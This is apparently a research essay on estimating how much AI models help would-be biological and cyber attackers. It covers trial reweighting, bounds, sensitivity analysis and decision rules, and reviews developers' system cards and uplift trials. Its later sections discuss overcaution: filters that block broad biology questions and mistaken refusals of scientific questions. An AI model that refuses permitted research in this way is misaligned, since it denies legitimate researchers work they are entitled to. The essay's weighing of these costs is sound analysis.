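Reweighting makes the answer depend heavily on the group the trial tested least. In the invented trial, only five specialists have AI, so one more success among them raises their measured success rate by 20 points. That one success raises the trial's own average uplift by 1 point but the reweighted uplift by 6.

The standard errors show the same problem. With n₀ people without AI and n₁ people with it, the variance of a group's uplift is:

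p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁

The square root of each group's variance is its standard error, which is 2.9 points for novices, 10.3 for people with some training and 30.3 for specialists. To get the variance of the average uplift, the analyst multiplies each group's variance by the square of its share and adds the results. The standard error of the average uplift is 3.6 points with the trial's shares and 10.5 with the target's, where the ten specialists account for three-quarters of the variance. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −3 to 11 points with the trial's shares and −10 to 31 with the target's.

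A common summary of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the effective sample size is 200² ÷ 571, or 70, so the weighted trial is roughly as precise as a trial with 70 people who all count equally. This overstates the precision, because the formula assumes that results vary equally in every group. Novices nearly always fail, so their results vary little, while specialists' results vary a lot. When the calculation includes these differences, the 200 people in the trial give the same precision as about 51 people recruited in the target's proportions.

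The loss can be large enough that reweighting makes the estimate less accurate. If the analyst ignored the mix and reported 4.4 points for the target population, the estimate would be 6 points too low on average, with a standard error of 3.6 points. Its typical error would be 7.0 points (the square root of 6² + 3.6²). The reweighted estimate is right on average, but its typical error is 10.5 points. With the same proportions of each group, reweighting is more accurate only when the trial has more than about 540 people.

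Dahabreh and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated trials whose participants gained more from a treatment than the target population did. The typical errors below combine the bias and variance they report for cohorts of 2,000 people, the smallest of their three sizes.

| People in the simulated trial | No adjustment | Odds weighting | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.28 |
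| 500 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

In the simulation, weighting did worse than no adjustment with 200 people but better with 1,000. Outcome modelling did best throughout, but the simulation gave each model the correct form, which an analyst studying attackers would have to guess.

None of this justifies using the trial's average for a different population. The average's error always goes in the same direction, and recruiting more people of the same kinds only narrows the interval around the wrong answer. In a small trial, the wide interval reflects the real uncertainty. The breast cancer trial's interval also widened, though much less, from 3.7 to 5.8 percentage points.

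### Trimming, smoothing and oversampling

Analysts often limit the largest weights, which is called trimming. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* describes a common rule that reduces the largest 1% of weights to the 99th percentile. This rule would change nothing in the invented trial, because the 5% who are specialists all share the largest weight. Capping every weight at 3 would lower the standard error from 10.5 points to 8.1, but it would also lower the estimated uplift from 10.4 points to 8.7.

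The trimmed estimate is correct for a population with about 18% specialists, but the target has 30%. Trimming is a poor choice if the rare participants gain most, because it then systematically understates the danger. It may also add little precision. In *Association between asthma and juvenile idiopathic arthritis in children*, weighting reduced the effective sample to 16% of the original, and trimming raised it only to 21%. An analyst who trims should therefore publish the untrimmed result as well.

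Trimming also doesn't correct a wrong model of who joins the trial. In simulations from *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, weights from a wrong model sometimes left more bias than no weighting. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011) found in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* that misspecified logistic regression models increased both bias and standard errors.

Smoothing, by contrast, keeps each group's share of the target population and makes the group estimates less erratic. *Know your population and know your model* (2019) illustrates the general approach with simulated data on a treatment for maths anxiety. It models students' anxiety before and after the treatment by gender and subject, predicts the result for every undergraduate at the university and averages the predictions. A model of this kind can also pull each group's estimate towards the others,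 most strongly for the groups with the least data. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate did something similar across laboratory tasks.

Suppose the analyst models the three groups' uplifts as varying around a common average with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measured uplifts happen to equal the true ones. The novices' estimate rises only slightly, from 2 points to 2.2. The estimate for people with some training falls from 8 to 6.5, and the specialists' falls from 20 to 6.6, because a sample of ten specialists is weak evidence that specialists are unusual. The reweighted uplift is then 5.7 points, with a standard error of 6.4. This estimate is steadier but well below the true value of 10.4.

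A different model, in which uplift rises steadily with skill, would lower the specialists' estimate less. Choosing between these models requires knowing how uplift changes with skill, which existing trials haven't established. With so few specialists, the estimate depends largely on the model, so researchers should choose one before they see the data and also report results from at least one alternative.

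Oversampling avoids the problem by recruiting more of the rare users. The table compares three ways to choose 200 participants, using the same success rates as before.

| Novices, trained people and specialists recruited (all figures invented) | Standard error for a 70/25/5 mix | Standard error for a 20/50/30 mix |
|---|---|---|
| 140, 50 and 10 | 3.6 points | 10.5 points |
| About 67 of each | 3.7 points | 5.7 points |
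| 40, 100 and 60 | 4.2 points | 5.3 points |

Recruiting equal numbers from each group barely raises the standard error if the target population is mostly novices, and nearly halves it otherwise. The main drawback is a less precise estimate for novices alone, with a standard error of 4.2 points instead of 2.9. Equal groups are therefore a good default when the mix is unknown.

Specialists are harder to find and cost more, but OpenAI's 2024 trial recruited 50 biologists with PhDs for written tasks, so recruiting 67 may be feasible. Without oversampling, the trial would need almost 1,700 people to reach a standard error of 3.6 points for the 20/50/30 mix.

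### Do the assumptions hold for would-be attackers?

A reweighted estimate requires a sound trial and three assumptions about how the trial relates to the target population. Adding participants can make the estimate more precise, but more data of the same kind can't make those assumptions true.

One assumption is that the analyst has adjusted for every trait that both changes uplift and differs between the two populations. Dahabreh and colleagues call this "a strong and untestable assumption", since the analyst has no results from the target population to check it against. It is doubtful for would-be attackers. Suppose that people with some training gain 12 points if they are good at using AI and 4 points if they aren't. The trial has equal numbers of these two kinds of trained people, which gives the 8 points in the table. If 90% of trained attackers are good at using AI, their average uplift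 is 11.2 points and the target population's average is 12.0. Reweighting by training alone still gives 10.4.

Measuring a trait that only correlates with the one that matters may not help. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the result of a Los Angeles trial to New York. The treatment's effect varies with age, but nobody has recorded age, only language skill, which tends to rise with age. New Yorkers have a different level of language skill. If they are also older, the analyst needs to adjust for that. If they are the same age but learn languages earlier, the trial's result applies unchanged, and reweighting by language skill would introduce an error. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so the analyst needs outside knowledge of why the populations differ.

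Reweighting by academic degree could mislead in the same way. Suppose practical skill affects uplift and degrees are only a stand-in for that skill. Trial participants with biology degrees might be current students who use a laboratory every week, while attackers with the same degrees might not have used one for ten years. Weighting the participants to match the share of attackers with degrees would then not match the share with practical skill.

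The trial must also include every kind of person in the target population. If 10% of attackers work in state teams and nobody in the trial resembles them, the formula for their weight divides by zero. A regression model would still produce a number for them, but only by assuming that the pattern among other people also holds for them. The analyst can instead report an estimate for the other 90% and set bounds on the rest.

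Eligibility rules make this gap easy to find in real trials. Hong and colleagues admitted only people with little laboratory experience, so no set of weights can make their sample include experienced technicians. Dahabreh and colleagues note that excluding people by a trait isn't a problem if the trait doesn't matter once the analyst has accounted for the others. Living outside Massachusetts, where Hong and colleagues did all their recruiting, may well be such a trait, but laboratory experience probably isn't. Intent is a harder case, because presumably no participant wants to cause harm. If intent matters only because it makes people persist, researchers could measure persistence instead. If it also changes how people use AI or what risks they take, the trial has no participants who can represent people who want to cause harm.

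Finally, AI access must be the same in the trial as it is for attackers, and taking part in the trial must not itself affect success. Webster-Clark and colleagues could apply a trial from 2002–2010 to patients diagnosed in 2018–2022 because they were asking about the same two chemotherapy regimens. An attacker may have a newer model, months to practise, or an account that the company closes halfway through. The control condition must also match what attackers would otherwise use. Attackers can share methods that work, so one person's access may raise another's chance of success. Reweighting participants corrects none of these differences. An analyst can narrow the claim to the uplift that attackers would get from exactly the access the trial provided, but that may not be the uplift a decision-maker needs to know.

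### Reweighting without a sample of attackers

Even if all three assumptions held, the analyst would need to know the target population's traits, and no register records those of would-be attackers. Dahabreh and colleagues had unusually good data of this kind when they reanalysed a trial of heart surgery. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 780 agreed to random assignment and 1,319 declined, but the researchers had recorded the same traits for both groups. Surgery lowered ten-year mortality by 3.0 percentage points in the trial and by an estimated 1.3 to 1.9 points among those who declined, with wide intervals that included zero in every case.

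A trial's result can sometimes be reweighted without individual records from the target population. Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, describe methods that choose weights so that the trial's averages match published averages for that population. When the target data lack a trait that the trial recorded, *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* offers ways to test how much the result depends on that trait. For attackers, though, even the averages have to be assumed. Adamson and colleagues advise researchers not to attempt a formal analysis when they can't reasonably meet the key assumptions, and to consider describing how the populations differ instead.

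Under that advice, an analyst can't present 10.4 points as the uplift for real attackers, but can say that average uplift would be 10.4 points if attackers were 20% novices, 50% trained people and 30% specialists, and each group gained as much as its counterpart in the trial. The analyst can repeat the calculation for several mixes. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine* did something similar with two drug-treatment trials, using separate weights for three real-world populations.

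The misuse trials by Hong, Zhang and Aguirre and their colleagues, and OpenAI's biology trial, report results for the people they tested or for skill groups among them, but don't reweight those results to a population of attackers. It is unclear whether any other published misuse study has done so. Righetti's model of bioterrorism adds up groups much as reweighting does, but it uses judgements rather than trial results.

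When a trial publishes uplift by group, readers can do a simple reweighting themselves by averaging the group results according to each group's share of the new population. On the easiest hacking challenge in Aguirre and colleagues' trial, AI raised completion by 18 points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Average uplift would be 15.4 points in a population with 80% novices and 7.6 points in one with 20%. Both averages are highly uncertain because the two group results are, and they apply only to people like the participants, using the same chatbots on the same challenge. Adjusting for AI literacy as well would require data on each participant, including people with little technical skill but a lot of experience using AI.

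## What can be concluded when the mix of users cannot be measured?

An analyst who can't measure the mix can still work out the lowest and highest average uplift that any plausible mix would give. In the invented trial of 200 people, AI added 2 points among novices, 8 among people with some training and 20 among specialists. If attackers gain as much as their counterparts in the trial, their average uplift is between 2 and 20 points whatever the mix, because an average lies between the smallest and largest of the groups' uplifts.

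Rough knowledge of the mix narrows these bounds. If at least half of attackers are novices, the average is at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 points, which occurs when the other half are all specialists. If specialists also make up no more than 20%, the average is at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.4 points. The lower bound is 2 in both cases, because all attackers might be novices.

Suppose a company would strengthen its safeguards if average uplift reached 10 points. Bounds of 2 to 7.4 points are enough to show that it doesn't need to, but bounds of 2 to 11 leave the decision open because the average could be above or below 10. If the threshold were 25 points, the company could decide without knowing anything about the mix, because no mix would raise the average that high.

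Stronger assumptions give conclusions that are more informative but that fewer people will believe. The economist Manski (2026) calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. A company that would rather not add safeguards also has a reason to assume that specialists are rare. It should therefore publish the bounds under each assumption, from weakest to strongest, so that readers can stop at the last one they accept.

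### The mix at which the decision changes

Another approach is to find the mix at which the decision would change, which analysts call a tipping point. If attackers are all either novices or specialists and s is the specialists' share, average uplift is 2 + 18s points. It reaches 10 when s is 8/18, or 44%. People with some training lower the share of specialists needed:

| Share of attackers with some training (all figures invented) | Share of specialists at which average uplift reaches 10 points |
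|---|---|
| 0% | 44% |
| 25% | 36% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 75% | 19% |

If one analyst puts the specialists' share at 5% and another at 15%, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision, because both estimates are below every figure in the table. But if half of attackers have some training, an analyst who expects 30% specialists would strengthen the safeguards and one who expects 25% would not. Nobody can estimate the share of specialists among would-be attackers that precisely, so in this case the trial's results aren't enough to decide.

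The tipping point also depends on the measured uplifts. One more success among the five specialists with AI would have lowered the first figure in the table from 44% to 21%. One fewer success would have reduced their uplift to zero, and then no mix of novices and specialists would reach 10 points.

### Adding sampling error

Not knowing the mix of users is what Manski calls an identification problem, which a larger trial can't solve. Each group's result is also statistically imprecise.

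A cautious way to combine them is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for every mix that the assumptions allow, then report the lowest and highest values that appear in any of them:

| What the analyst assumes about the mix (all figures invented) | With no sampling error | 140 novices, 50 trained people, 10 specialists | About 67 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 to 20 | −39 to 79 | −9 to 43 |
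| At least half are novices | 2 to 11 | −19 to 41 | −6 to 23 |
| Also, at most 20% are specialists | 2 to 7.4 | −7 to 21 | −6 to 15 |

With 200 people, the trial can no longer rule out an average uplift of 10 points, even under the strongest assumptions. Ruling it out would take about 1,900 people, with equal numbers from each group. Without any assumption about the mix, no trial could rule it out, because most users could be specialists, whose true uplift is 20 points.

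### Traits that nobody recorded

So far the bounds have assumed that novices who attack gain as much as novices who volunteer. That fails if attackers more often have some unrecorded trait that changes uplift. For a trait that people either have or lack, the correction is:

change in average uplift = extra uplift of people with the trait × (their share of the target − their share of the trial)

Suppose determined people gain 10 points more from AI than others of the same skill, and make up 10% of the trial but 90% of attackers. The estimate then rises by 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 points. For example, the trial's average gain of 2 points among novices could combine 11 points for determined people with 1 point for everyone else. If 90% of novices were determined, their average gain would be 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10 points. But if determination helped people succeed without AI, determined people could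 gain less from AI than others, and the estimate would then fall.

Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues (2016) derive a general version of this formula in *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects*. They treat all the unrecorded effect modifiers as a single trait and count only the part of it that the recorded traits don't explain. For instance, if specialists tend to be more determined, giving them more weight also gives determined people more weight. If this reweighting raised the determined share of the trial from 10% to 30%, the remaining correction would be 6 points instead of 8.

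Nguyen and colleagues tried a related method on a trial of help with quitting smoking for people in treatment for drug or alcohol use. The treatment reduced smoking by about ten cigarettes a day on average, but it did less for people with more severe cigarette addiction. The national survey that described the target population had not measured severity, which averaged 4.05 on a five-point scale in the trial. They therefore repeated the calculation for averages from 3 to 5:

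| Assumed average severity in the target population | Estimated reduction in cigarettes per day | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.9 | 7.2 to 12.5 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 2.3 to 8.0 |

The treatment helped under every assumption they considered, but its benefit could be half as large under one as under another. Their task was easier than an uplift analyst's in one respect, because the trial had recorded severity. They could estimate how strongly severity changed the effect and had to guess only the average severity in the target population. An uplift analyst would have to guess both the average determination of users and how strongly determination changes the effect.

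When both are guesses, a grid shows which combinations would change the decision. The grid below starts from the estimate of 7.4 points for a population of 50% novices, 30% trained people and 20% specialists.

| Extra uplift of determined people (all figures invented) | Share 20 points higher among attackers | 50 points higher | 80 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8.4 | 9.9 | 11.4 |
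| 10 points | 9.4 | 12.4 | 15.4 |
| 20 points | 11.4 | 17.4 | 23.4 |

The estimate reaches 10 points if the correction is at least 2.6 points. In *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026) suggest judging the size of such a correction by comparing the unrecorded trait with a recorded one. In their example, an unrecorded trait would need to be twice as strong as age, the strongest recorded modifier, to reverse a conclusion. In the invented trial, adjusting for skill raised the estimate by 3 points, from 4.4 to 7.4. An unrecorded trait nearly as important as skill would therefore be enough to change the decision, so a conclusion of "below 10 points" is fragile.

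This comparison is less helpful for intent, because no trial has recorded anything similar. The usefulness of a sensitivity analysis also depends on the range it considers. In Asiaee and colleagues' simulation, bounds that allowed only for bias never contained the true effect when the assumed strength of the trait was too low, and always did once it was high enough. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model for Generalization* (2025) emphasises that the trial's data can't reveal the true strength. The analyst therefore has to defend the range on other grounds.

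### Groups absent from the trial

If the trial didn't test some group of attackers, an analyst can start by assuming nothing about that group's results. Suppose the untested group is state teams, who make up 10% of attackers, and the other 90% have an average uplift of 7.4 points. In principle, AI could change the state teams' success rate by anything from −100 to +100 points. The overall average is then between −3.3 and 16.7 points (0.9 × 7.4 ± 10).

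Manski developed bounds of this kind for surveys with missing answers. When an outcome is either 0 or 1, the gap between the bounds on its average equals the share of people with missing data. Uplift is the difference between two success rates, and both are missing for the state teams, so the gap here is 20 percentage points, twice the teams' 10% share.

Such bounds often include zero, so *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls them "often uninteresting from a practical perspective". Further assumptions can make them more useful. If AI never turns a success into a failure, the average is between 6.7 and 16.7 points. If state teams also succeed at least 70% of the time without AI, they can gain at most 30 points, and the upper bound falls to 9.7.

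The last assumption is enough to settle the decision, and an analyst could check it against past state programmes. The assumption that AI never lowers a user's performance is more doubtful, since the experts in Meta's hacking study completed slightly fewer phases with AI. But that assumption only raises the lower bound, so it doesn't matter to someone asking whether uplift might be above 10 points.

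### A range, a probability or the worst group

Analysts can report uncertainty about the mix as a range or as a probability distribution over possible mixes, or they can give the result for the plausible group with the most uplift. In the example, these could be "2 to 20 points", "a 46% chance of more than 10 points" and "20 points for specialists". All three come from the same trial results, but they could easily give readers different impressions of the danger.

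A range is the most cautious result to report, but readers tend to infer more than it supports. Given a range of 2 to 20, someone might take the midpoint, 11, as the best estimate, although nothing in the calculation makes it more likely than 3 or 19. A company could also quote only the 2 points in its publicity, while a critic quotes only the 20. A range of 2 to 7.4 looks reassuringly narrow to anyone who doesn't notice that it depends on assumptions about novices and specialists.

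Probabilities are easier to use in decisions. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain quantities and update their probabilities as evidence arrives. The mix of attackers could be one of those quantities. The researchers argue that risk thresholds should be quantitative even when the inputs are uncertain, so that people can tell when an AI model is getting close to one.

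Choosing the initial distribution is difficult because there is no neutral way to express ignorance about the mix. Two analysts with no evidence about attackers could make different choices and get different results. One might treat every possible combination of the three shares as equally likely, which gives an expected uplift of 10 points and a 46% chance that uplift exceeds 10 points. The other might treat every share of novices from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and likewise every split of the remaining attackers between trained people and specialists. This gives an expected uplift of 8 points and a 29% chance that uplift exceeds 10 points.

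Analysts who assume different mixes of users would still disagree if they had more trial data. Records of real attacks could help, provided the analysts allow for attackers who escape detection. Until they have such evidence, they should show results for several mixes and say who chose them.

Evaluators can report the gain for the plausible group of users that AI helps most without knowing the mix. If specialists gain 20 points and no other group gains more, the average gain can't exceed 20 points, whatever the mix. The safety frameworks take a similar approach when they base a threshold on how much a model would help a particular kind of user. But a threshold based on a very small group could lead a company to restrict a model for everyone, even if that group almost never attacks. It could also miss a larger danger from people who gain less but try more often.

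The largest group result is also likely to be inflated by chance. If AI made no difference to anyone in the 200-person trial, the largest measured gain in any group would still average roughly 14 points, mostly because there are so few specialists. A company that strengthened its safeguards whenever any group's measured uplift reached 10 points would often do so when AI had no effect. Dividing the participants into more groups would make these false alarms more common.

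Researchers can reduce the problem by naming the groups in advance and recruiting enough people for each. If they must search for the most-uplifted group afterwards, they should use one part of the data to find it and another to measure its uplift. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) uses this kind of split in a method that doesn't require named groups. The method finds the worst average effect among any group that makes up at least a given share of the participants.

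In the invented trial, the 5% of participants who gain most are the specialists, at 20 points. The top 30% are the specialists and the people with some training, whose average is (0.05 × 20 + 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.3 = 10 points. Average uplift is therefore below 10 points in any group that resembles more than 30% of the participants. Jeong and Namkoong suggest reporting the share at which the average crosses a threshold, here 30% for a threshold of 10 points. This seems better than quoting 20 points alone because it shows how unusual attackers would have to be for their average uplift to reach the threshold. But the method needs larger samples for smaller groups, and it can't cover people who were not in the study.

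An analysis for a safety decision should give the range and its assumptions first, because readers who disagree with the assumptions can recalculate the range. It should then give the result for each plausible group, with its confidence interval. A probability is worth adding if the analyst has some evidence for the distribution behind it.

### Choosing when the range includes the threshold

Suppose the analyst's range is 2 to 11 points. Stronger safeguards would remove all the uplift but would also obstruct legitimate research, and the company considers that cost as bad as 8 points of uplift. The loss from each choice depends on the true uplift:

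| Choice (all figures invented) | Loss if uplift is 2 points | Loss if uplift is 11 points | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep ordinary safeguards | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Strengthen safeguards | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Manski describes two rules for decisions like this. The maximin rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. That means strengthening the safeguards, because their worst outcome is 8, compared with 11 for ordinary safeguards. The minimax-regret rule is to compare how much worse each option could be than the best choice for the same true uplift, and choose the one where that gap is smallest. Ordinary safeguards could be up to 3 points worse than stronger ones, while stronger safeguards could be up to 6 points worse than ordinary ones, so following this rule means keeping the ordinary safeguards.

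If the range were 2 to 20 points, the largest regret from ordinary safeguards would be 12, and both rules would favour strengthening them. Uncertainty that raises the top of the range therefore strengthens the case for precaution under either rule. Manski accepts that neither rule can be proved optimal. Their advantage is that the company has to state the range and the burden it assigns to safeguards, so outsiders can dispute them.

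Manski is more critical of the usual alternative of acting only on a statistically significant result. Nothing in the theory justifies the conventional error rates, and the test does not account for how serious each mistake would be.

Under minimax regret, the best choice can also be to treat some people one way and the rest another, which limits the damage from either mistake. In the example, the company would apply the stronger safeguards to a third of users. Choosing those users at random would work badly, because attackers could open new accounts until they got one with ordinary safeguards. Dividing users by what the company knows about them makes more sense. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the form available for general use, has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks.

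### Decisions based on "cannot rule out"

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave enough uplift to require them. The evidence included virology tasks, tests by outside experts and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8–10 contractors in the trial had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the difference in average score between two groups of nine would have a 95% confidence interval of about 20 points either way. Even if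 the groups had scored the same, a trial of that size could not have ruled out a large uplift.

A failure to rule out the risk may therefore be due as much to a small trial as to a dangerous model. But waiting for a significant result would be worse, because a company could avoid adding safeguards by running trials too small to detect an effect. Under Anthropic's approach, a company that wants to avoid adding safeguards has a reason to run larger trials, which is the better incentive when the threshold involves catastrophic harm.

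OpenAI has made a similar choice in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" as a precaution, according to the model's system card. Under the definition that Jackson and colleagues quote, a model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The definition doesn't specify a type of user, so OpenAI can apply it without knowing the mix, but the rating doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed. Jackson and colleagues criticise industry thresholds for relying on capability tests that are only weakly connected to evidence about real threats.

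Anthropic assesses models separately against its thresholds for known weapons (CB-1, for people with basic technical backgrounds) and novel weapons (CB-2, for well-resourced teams). In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 in September. Separate assessments are better than a single average, which could hide a large uplift for one group if the uplift for another is small.

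The CB-2 judgement is the more uncertain of the two. In June Anthropic called it much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In its outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR notes that the assessment depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated evaluation for CB-2 since May.

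A model can significantly help such attackers without crossing the threshold, which requires it to replace a world-leading specialist. The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that an earlier wording covered any significant help to such attackers, so the new one is strictly harder to meet. He also doubts that a lack of top specialists is the only obstacle. The objection seems right about measurement, because a threshold based on replacing specialists can miss uplift that matters. Anthropic does at least report significant uplift below the threshold, so readers can see the difference.

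### What precaution costs researchers

Legitimate biologists far outnumber attackers, so even an accurate filter mostly interrupts legitimate work. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 researchers and 10 attackers use a model, and a filter stops 2% of the researchers and 90% of the attackers. It stops 2,000 researchers and 9 attackers. If the model would have raised each attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the filter prevents 0.9 successful attacks on average, and interrupts about 2,200 researchers for each one prevented. If the model would have raised that chance by only 2 points, the filter interrupts about 11,000 researchers for each successful attack prevented.

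In this example, uncertainty about the mix therefore changes the number of researchers interrupted by the precaution fivefold. Interrupting even the higher number is probably justified if a success could start an epidemic, but probably not if it would do little damage. The number also understates the downside of the precaution if some of those researchers are working on vaccines or other defences.

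Writing for METR, Righetti treats when to build safeguards and when to rely on them as separate questions. He argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Using them early also lets companies find and fix mistaken refusals of scientific questions. He accepts that a higher level of risk may be tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the safeguards.

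The case for precaution is strongest when the possible harm is catastrophic, the upper end of the range is well above the threshold, and the safeguards affect only a narrow set of requests. Catastrophic harm favors precaution because a company can later relax an unnecessary filter but can't undo an epidemic. Blocking almost all biology questions, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5, is harder to justify for long because it affects many people whose questions wouldn't help an attacker.

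A precautionary decision also needs a condition for ending it. Trials of volunteers cannot measure the mix of attackers, so a company that waits to learn it could keep its restrictions indefinitely. The company could instead commit to relaxing them if the upper confidence limit on the AI's effect fell below a stated number of points for every plausible group, in a trial large enough to make that result possible.

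## How can uplift be tracked while users, models and baselines change?

A trial large enough to justify lifting a restriction may take so long that its result no longer applies to current users, models and search tools. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that even the same participants would perform differently six months later, because they would be more familiar with language models. Developers keep updating those models, and the control group's tools change as search engines add AI. Easier AI tools may also attract new attackers, which would change the mix of people over which an analyst averages AI's effect.

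A single uplift figure can hide these changes. If AI built into ordinary search engines helps the control group enough, uplift falls even if people using the newest model succeed more often than before. Anyone tracking uplift therefore needs the success rates of both groups from every trial.

### Did the effect change, or the people?

Average uplift can rise because AI helps each kind of user more, or because more of the users are of the kind it helps most. An invented example separates the two:

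| All figures invented | Novices' share | Novices' uplift | Trained people's share | Trained people's uplift | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 80% | 2 points | 20% | 10 points | 3.6 points |
| Later trial | 50% | 4 points | 50% | 12 points | 8.0 points |

The average rose by 4.4 points. Of these, 2.4 points came from the change in mix, calculated by multiplying each group's change in share by its average uplift across the two trials and adding the results (−0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 11). The other 2.0 points came from larger effects within the groups, calculated by multiplying each group's change in uplift by its average share and adding the results (0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 2).

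The split doesn't depend on the order of calculation only because both groups' uplift rose by the same 2 points. If novices' uplift had risen from 2 to 3 and trained people's from 10 to 16, the average would have risen by 5.9 points. An analyst would attribute 2.4 of those points to the mix if they changed the mix first, but 3.9 if they changed the effects first. Using the average of the before and after values for both shares and uplifts gives 3.15, halfway between. That is a reasonable convention, but other splits are also consistent with the data.

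Average uplift can rise even while AI becomes less helpful to everyone. If uplift fell to 1 point for novices and 9 points for trained people, but the trained share of participants grew from 20% to 60%, the average would rise from 3.6 points to 5.8.

The result also depends on how the analyst defines the groups. Suppose people with the same laboratory experience learn to use AI better. Grouping people by laboratory experience counts this improvement as a larger effect, while grouping them by AI literacy counts it as a change in mix, because some people move from the low group to the high one. Researchers should measure AI literacy in the same way in every trial. Asking how often people use chatbots is not enough, because frequent users in 2026 may have quite different skills from frequent users in 2024.

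Nobody knows the mix of attackers at either date, so an analyst can't split a change in their average uplift this way. But an analyst can apply one fixed mix to every trial, much as a price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Average uplift rises from 3.6 to 5.6 points with the first trial's mix, and from 6 to 8 points with an even mix. Because the mix is held fixed, the 2-point rise in each case comes from larger effects and not from changes in recruitment.

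### When AI changes who attacks

A fixed mix of users leaves out people who attempt an attack only because AI makes it look feasible. Suppose that without AI, 10 novices and 40 trained people each make one attempt, with success rates of 1% and 10%. AI raises those rates to 5% and 25%. The last row assumes that AI also leads another 190 novices to try.

| All figures invented | Attempts | Expected successes | Average uplift per attempt |
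|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 4.1 | – |
| AI, same attackers | 50 | 10.5 | 12.8 points |
| AI, more novices | 240 | 20.0 | 5.8 points |

The new attackers cut average uplift by more than half, because novices gain less than trained people. Yet the number of successes that AI adds rises from 6.4 to 15.9. Tracking only average uplift per attacker would therefore suggest that the danger was falling. Tracking the total number of added successes avoids this mistake, but it requires estimating how many people try.

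That estimate is mostly guesswork. Righetti's model of bioterrorism doubles the rate of attempts by people without a PhD, based on judgement alone. People also decide whether to try based on what they think AI can do for them, and they may be wrong. Fortune reported that 16 software developers in a 2025 experiment expected AI to make them faster, but it slowed them down. AI could attract novices to attacks in which it gives them no real help, and a few of them might succeed anyway.

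### What Anthropic's trials can and can't be compared with

Anthropic has published more human trials in biology than most developers, so its system cards (the reports that accompany its models) seem well suited to tracking uplift from one model to the next. The table covers the main biology exercises in which people planned or designed something.

| Model and date of card | People with the model | Comparison group | Task and time | Scoring and result |
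|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 8–10 per model | Basic internet, 8–10 people | Plan for acquiring a biological weapon, up to 2 days | Rubric score: 63% with Opus 4, 42% with Sonnet 4, 25% with internet |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 10 PhD-level biologists | Internet only, 11 people | Written virology protocol, 16 hours within 4 days | 5.6 critical failures out of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 12 PhD-level biologists, plus 10 with Opus 4.6 | Internet only, 6 people | Written virology protocol, 16 hours within 3 days | 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
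| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 10 PhD-level biologists | None described | Plan for a catastrophic scenario, up to 16 hours | Graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 5 non-expert teams of three | None described | Plan for a catastrophic scenario | Teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps; every plan had critical gaps |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 6 biologists, each paired with an AI expert | None | Defence against an engineered crop disease, 16 hours | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team |
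| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 5 biologists, each paired with an AI expert | None | Defence against an engineered crop disease, 16 hours | Specialist teams slightly ahead |

The first trial supports a comparison between Opus 4 and the internet, and a weaker one between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, because Anthropic gave the Sonnet group an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic also re-marked an earlier round of testing under an updated scheme, which gave an uplift ratio of 1.53 for an older model, Sonnet 3.7. Re-marking takes little effort and helps track results across rounds, but it can't correct for differences between the rounds' participants.

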